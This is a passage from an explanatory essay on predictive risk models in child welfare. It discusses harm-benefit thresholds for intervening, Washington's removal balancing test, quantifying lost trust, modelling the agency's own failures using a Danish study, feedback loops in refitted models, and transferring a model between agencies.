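The rule could also give a bad agency an excuse to do nothing. When services are scarce, a child with a 50 percent risk faces 30 points of expected harm at home (0.5 × 60). Acting would avert only 5 points and cause 6, so under the rule, the agency would leave her there. But if the agency restored the service, acting would avert 15 points and still cause only 6. An agency that uses the rule should therefore compare every response it could fund, including better services, instead of only comparing its current intervention with doing nothing.

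To use the rule, an agency needs causal estimates of *b* and *c* for each kind of action, and these are hard to get. When Grimon and Mills simulated letting the Colorado algorithm decide alone, they couldn't observe how children the team had screened out would have fared if the agency had investigated, so they tried a range of values for how much an investigation reduces harm and assumed that it helps all these children equally. An agency also can't use a placement score like the AFST's as *p*, because the score doesn't estimate the chance of harm without an investigation.

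Some states already require a judgment of this kind. Since July 2023, Washington's courts have had to weigh possible imminent physical harm at home against the harm that removal is likely to do to the child, according to the Washington State Office of Civil Legal Aid's *Harm of Removal Balancing Test PPT Slides Handout* (2023). When removal is based on such danger, the Washington State Legislature also requires evidence that particular conditions in the home would cause the harm. A score built from statistical associations can't provide that evidence by itself. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2692* (2026), introduced in January, proposed replacing "imminent physical" harm with "a substantial risk of physical or emotional harm", which would probably allow more use of risk estimates.

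### Putting a number on lost trust

Critics could object that nobody can calculate *c*. After an investigation, a mother may stop telling her child's teacher about problems at home, and no database will record what the child lost. Ratner and Elmholdt cite the social work scholar Eileen Munro's warning that standardized measurement leads agencies to overvalue what they can measure and undervalue professional judgment. A formula for harm could make this worse.

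Any threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harm an agency can avert and the harm it causes. An agency that acts at a 20 percent risk is behaving as if the harm it can avert is five times the harm it causes. If it leaves lost trust out of the calculation, it is in effect counting that loss as zero.

If the agency doesn't know the exact figure, it can use a range. If *b* is 30 and people's estimates of *c* run from 4 to 12, the threshold is between 13 and 40 percent. Everyone who accepts that range would act on a family with a 50 percent risk and leave alone one with a 5 percent risk. For families in between, the decision depends on how heavily people weigh harms like lost trust, and workers would have to use their own judgment.

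Deciding who should choose the figure is also hard. Vickers, Kattan and Sargent (2007), in *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials*, let patients set their own thresholds. A patient who is undecided about a treatment that cuts her risk by 5 percentage points regards the bad outcome as about 20 times worse than the treatment. Vickers et al. found that a model for choosing chemotherapy would help patients with moderate thresholds but would, on average, harm those whose thresholds were very low or very high. A child welfare agency can't let each parent choose, because the child bears much of the harm if the parent is wrong. It could ask parents and former foster children how many families they would investigate to prevent one serious injury, but their answers would probably differ widely.

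Some harms also depend on facts that no study can observe. Suppose that 10 of 100 children would come to harm at home and 10 would come to harm in care. If they are the same ten children, removal makes no difference to anyone. If they are different children, removal protects ten and harms ten others. The totals are the same in both cases, and nobody can observe the same child both at home and in care. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives a formal account of decisions in which such differences matter. An agency that considers it worse to harm a safe child than to fail to protect an endangered one can't choose between home and care by comparing average outcomes.

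### Predicting the agency's failures

Developers could also model the agency itself. The model might predict which foster placements will break down within six months, which court-ordered classes will have long waiting lists, or which offices will lose the most workers. The predictions would go to managers, who can move staff, pay for more places in a class, or send help to a struggling foster family. Most of these events are also easier to measure than maltreatment, since resignations and waiting times appear directly in the agency's records.

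Models that account for the risk posed by the system are hard to find in regular use. New York City's forecasts of each borough's caseload come closest. The Kansas matching tool is also meant to prevent the agency's own mistakes, but it recommends foster homes for one child at a time and doesn't warn managers about wider problems.

A family score can also help check the agency's decisions. Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, analyzed 173,044 Danish referrals from 2016 and 2017 with a model that predicted removal within four months and had an AUC above 0.87. In 15.2 percent of the referrals where the agency had taken no action during the four-month investigation period, it intervened shortly afterward. They interpreted this as a sign that the agency's initial decision had been a mistake. More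 than 60 percent of these apparent mistakes had scores in the top fifth of all referrals.

A manager could use such scores to choose which closed cases to review. The study's figures imply that the agency later intervened in more than a third of the high-scoring cases it had first closed, so the reviews would often find a problem. But a late intervention doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong, because a parent may have lost a job or relapsed in the fifth month, or the agency may have agreed to help and taken too long to arrange it. The model also reproduces Danish removal decisions, so it can't detect a mistake that caseworkers make consistently.

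Models of the agency have practical limits too. If a county has 200 investigators and 50 leave each year, even several years of records will contain only a few hundred departures. A manager who sees that a particular worker is likely to quit may stop training her, so predicting turnover for whole offices would be safer. A model of placement breakdown would have to exclude routine moves like those in San Diego. If it relied mainly on children's behavior, foster parents who saw the scores might turn down the children who most needed a stable home.

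### Updating a model and moving it to another agency

Agencies can recalculate a family's score with new facts or refit the model to recent cases. Recalculating the score at each court review would help when the danger in a family is temporary, but only if workers record improvements as carefully as setbacks, since otherwise the score would mostly go up. Frequent updates also give the agency a reason to keep collecting information about families who no longer need its attention.

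Refitting a model can introduce errors if acting on its predictions has prevented bad outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how doctors who act on a prediction change the outcomes in later data. Suppose high scores lead a child welfare agency to help a certain kind of family, and fewer of their children enter care. A new model fitted to data from those years would give similar families low scores, and the agency might stop helping them. Developers can reduce this problem by recording what help each family received and predicting what would have happened without that help, although this requires the same untestable assumptions as any counterfactual model.

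A similar problem arises when an agency borrows another agency's model. The weights reflect the original agency's services, record-keeping and threshold for removal as well as its families. In Denmark, most removals involve teenagers or newborns. Rosholm and colleagues worried that this would bias their scores toward those ages, though their conclusions held when they adjusted for it. An agency that mostly removes children of primary school age could misjudge many families if it used the Danish weights unchanged.

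A model that predicts which injuries would occur without intervention might transfer better to other places, because it doesn't depend directly on when courts remove children. Sperrin and colleagues suggest that causal methods can make medical models more general in this way. But "no intervention" can mean different things in different places. In one county, a health nurse may still visit a family after the agency closes the report, while in another nobody does. *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* finds that researchers can estimate risks under a different treatment policy even when they can't validate a model in the new population, but again only by making assumptions they can't test.

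It is safer for an agency to reuse the method and refit the model on its own data. Rosholm and colleagues found that a very limited set of variables still gave good predictions, so an agency may not need records as extensive as Denmark's to build its own model. Before staff see any scores, the agency should test the model on its own recent cases and check each office separately, since two offices in the same county can differ as much as two counties.
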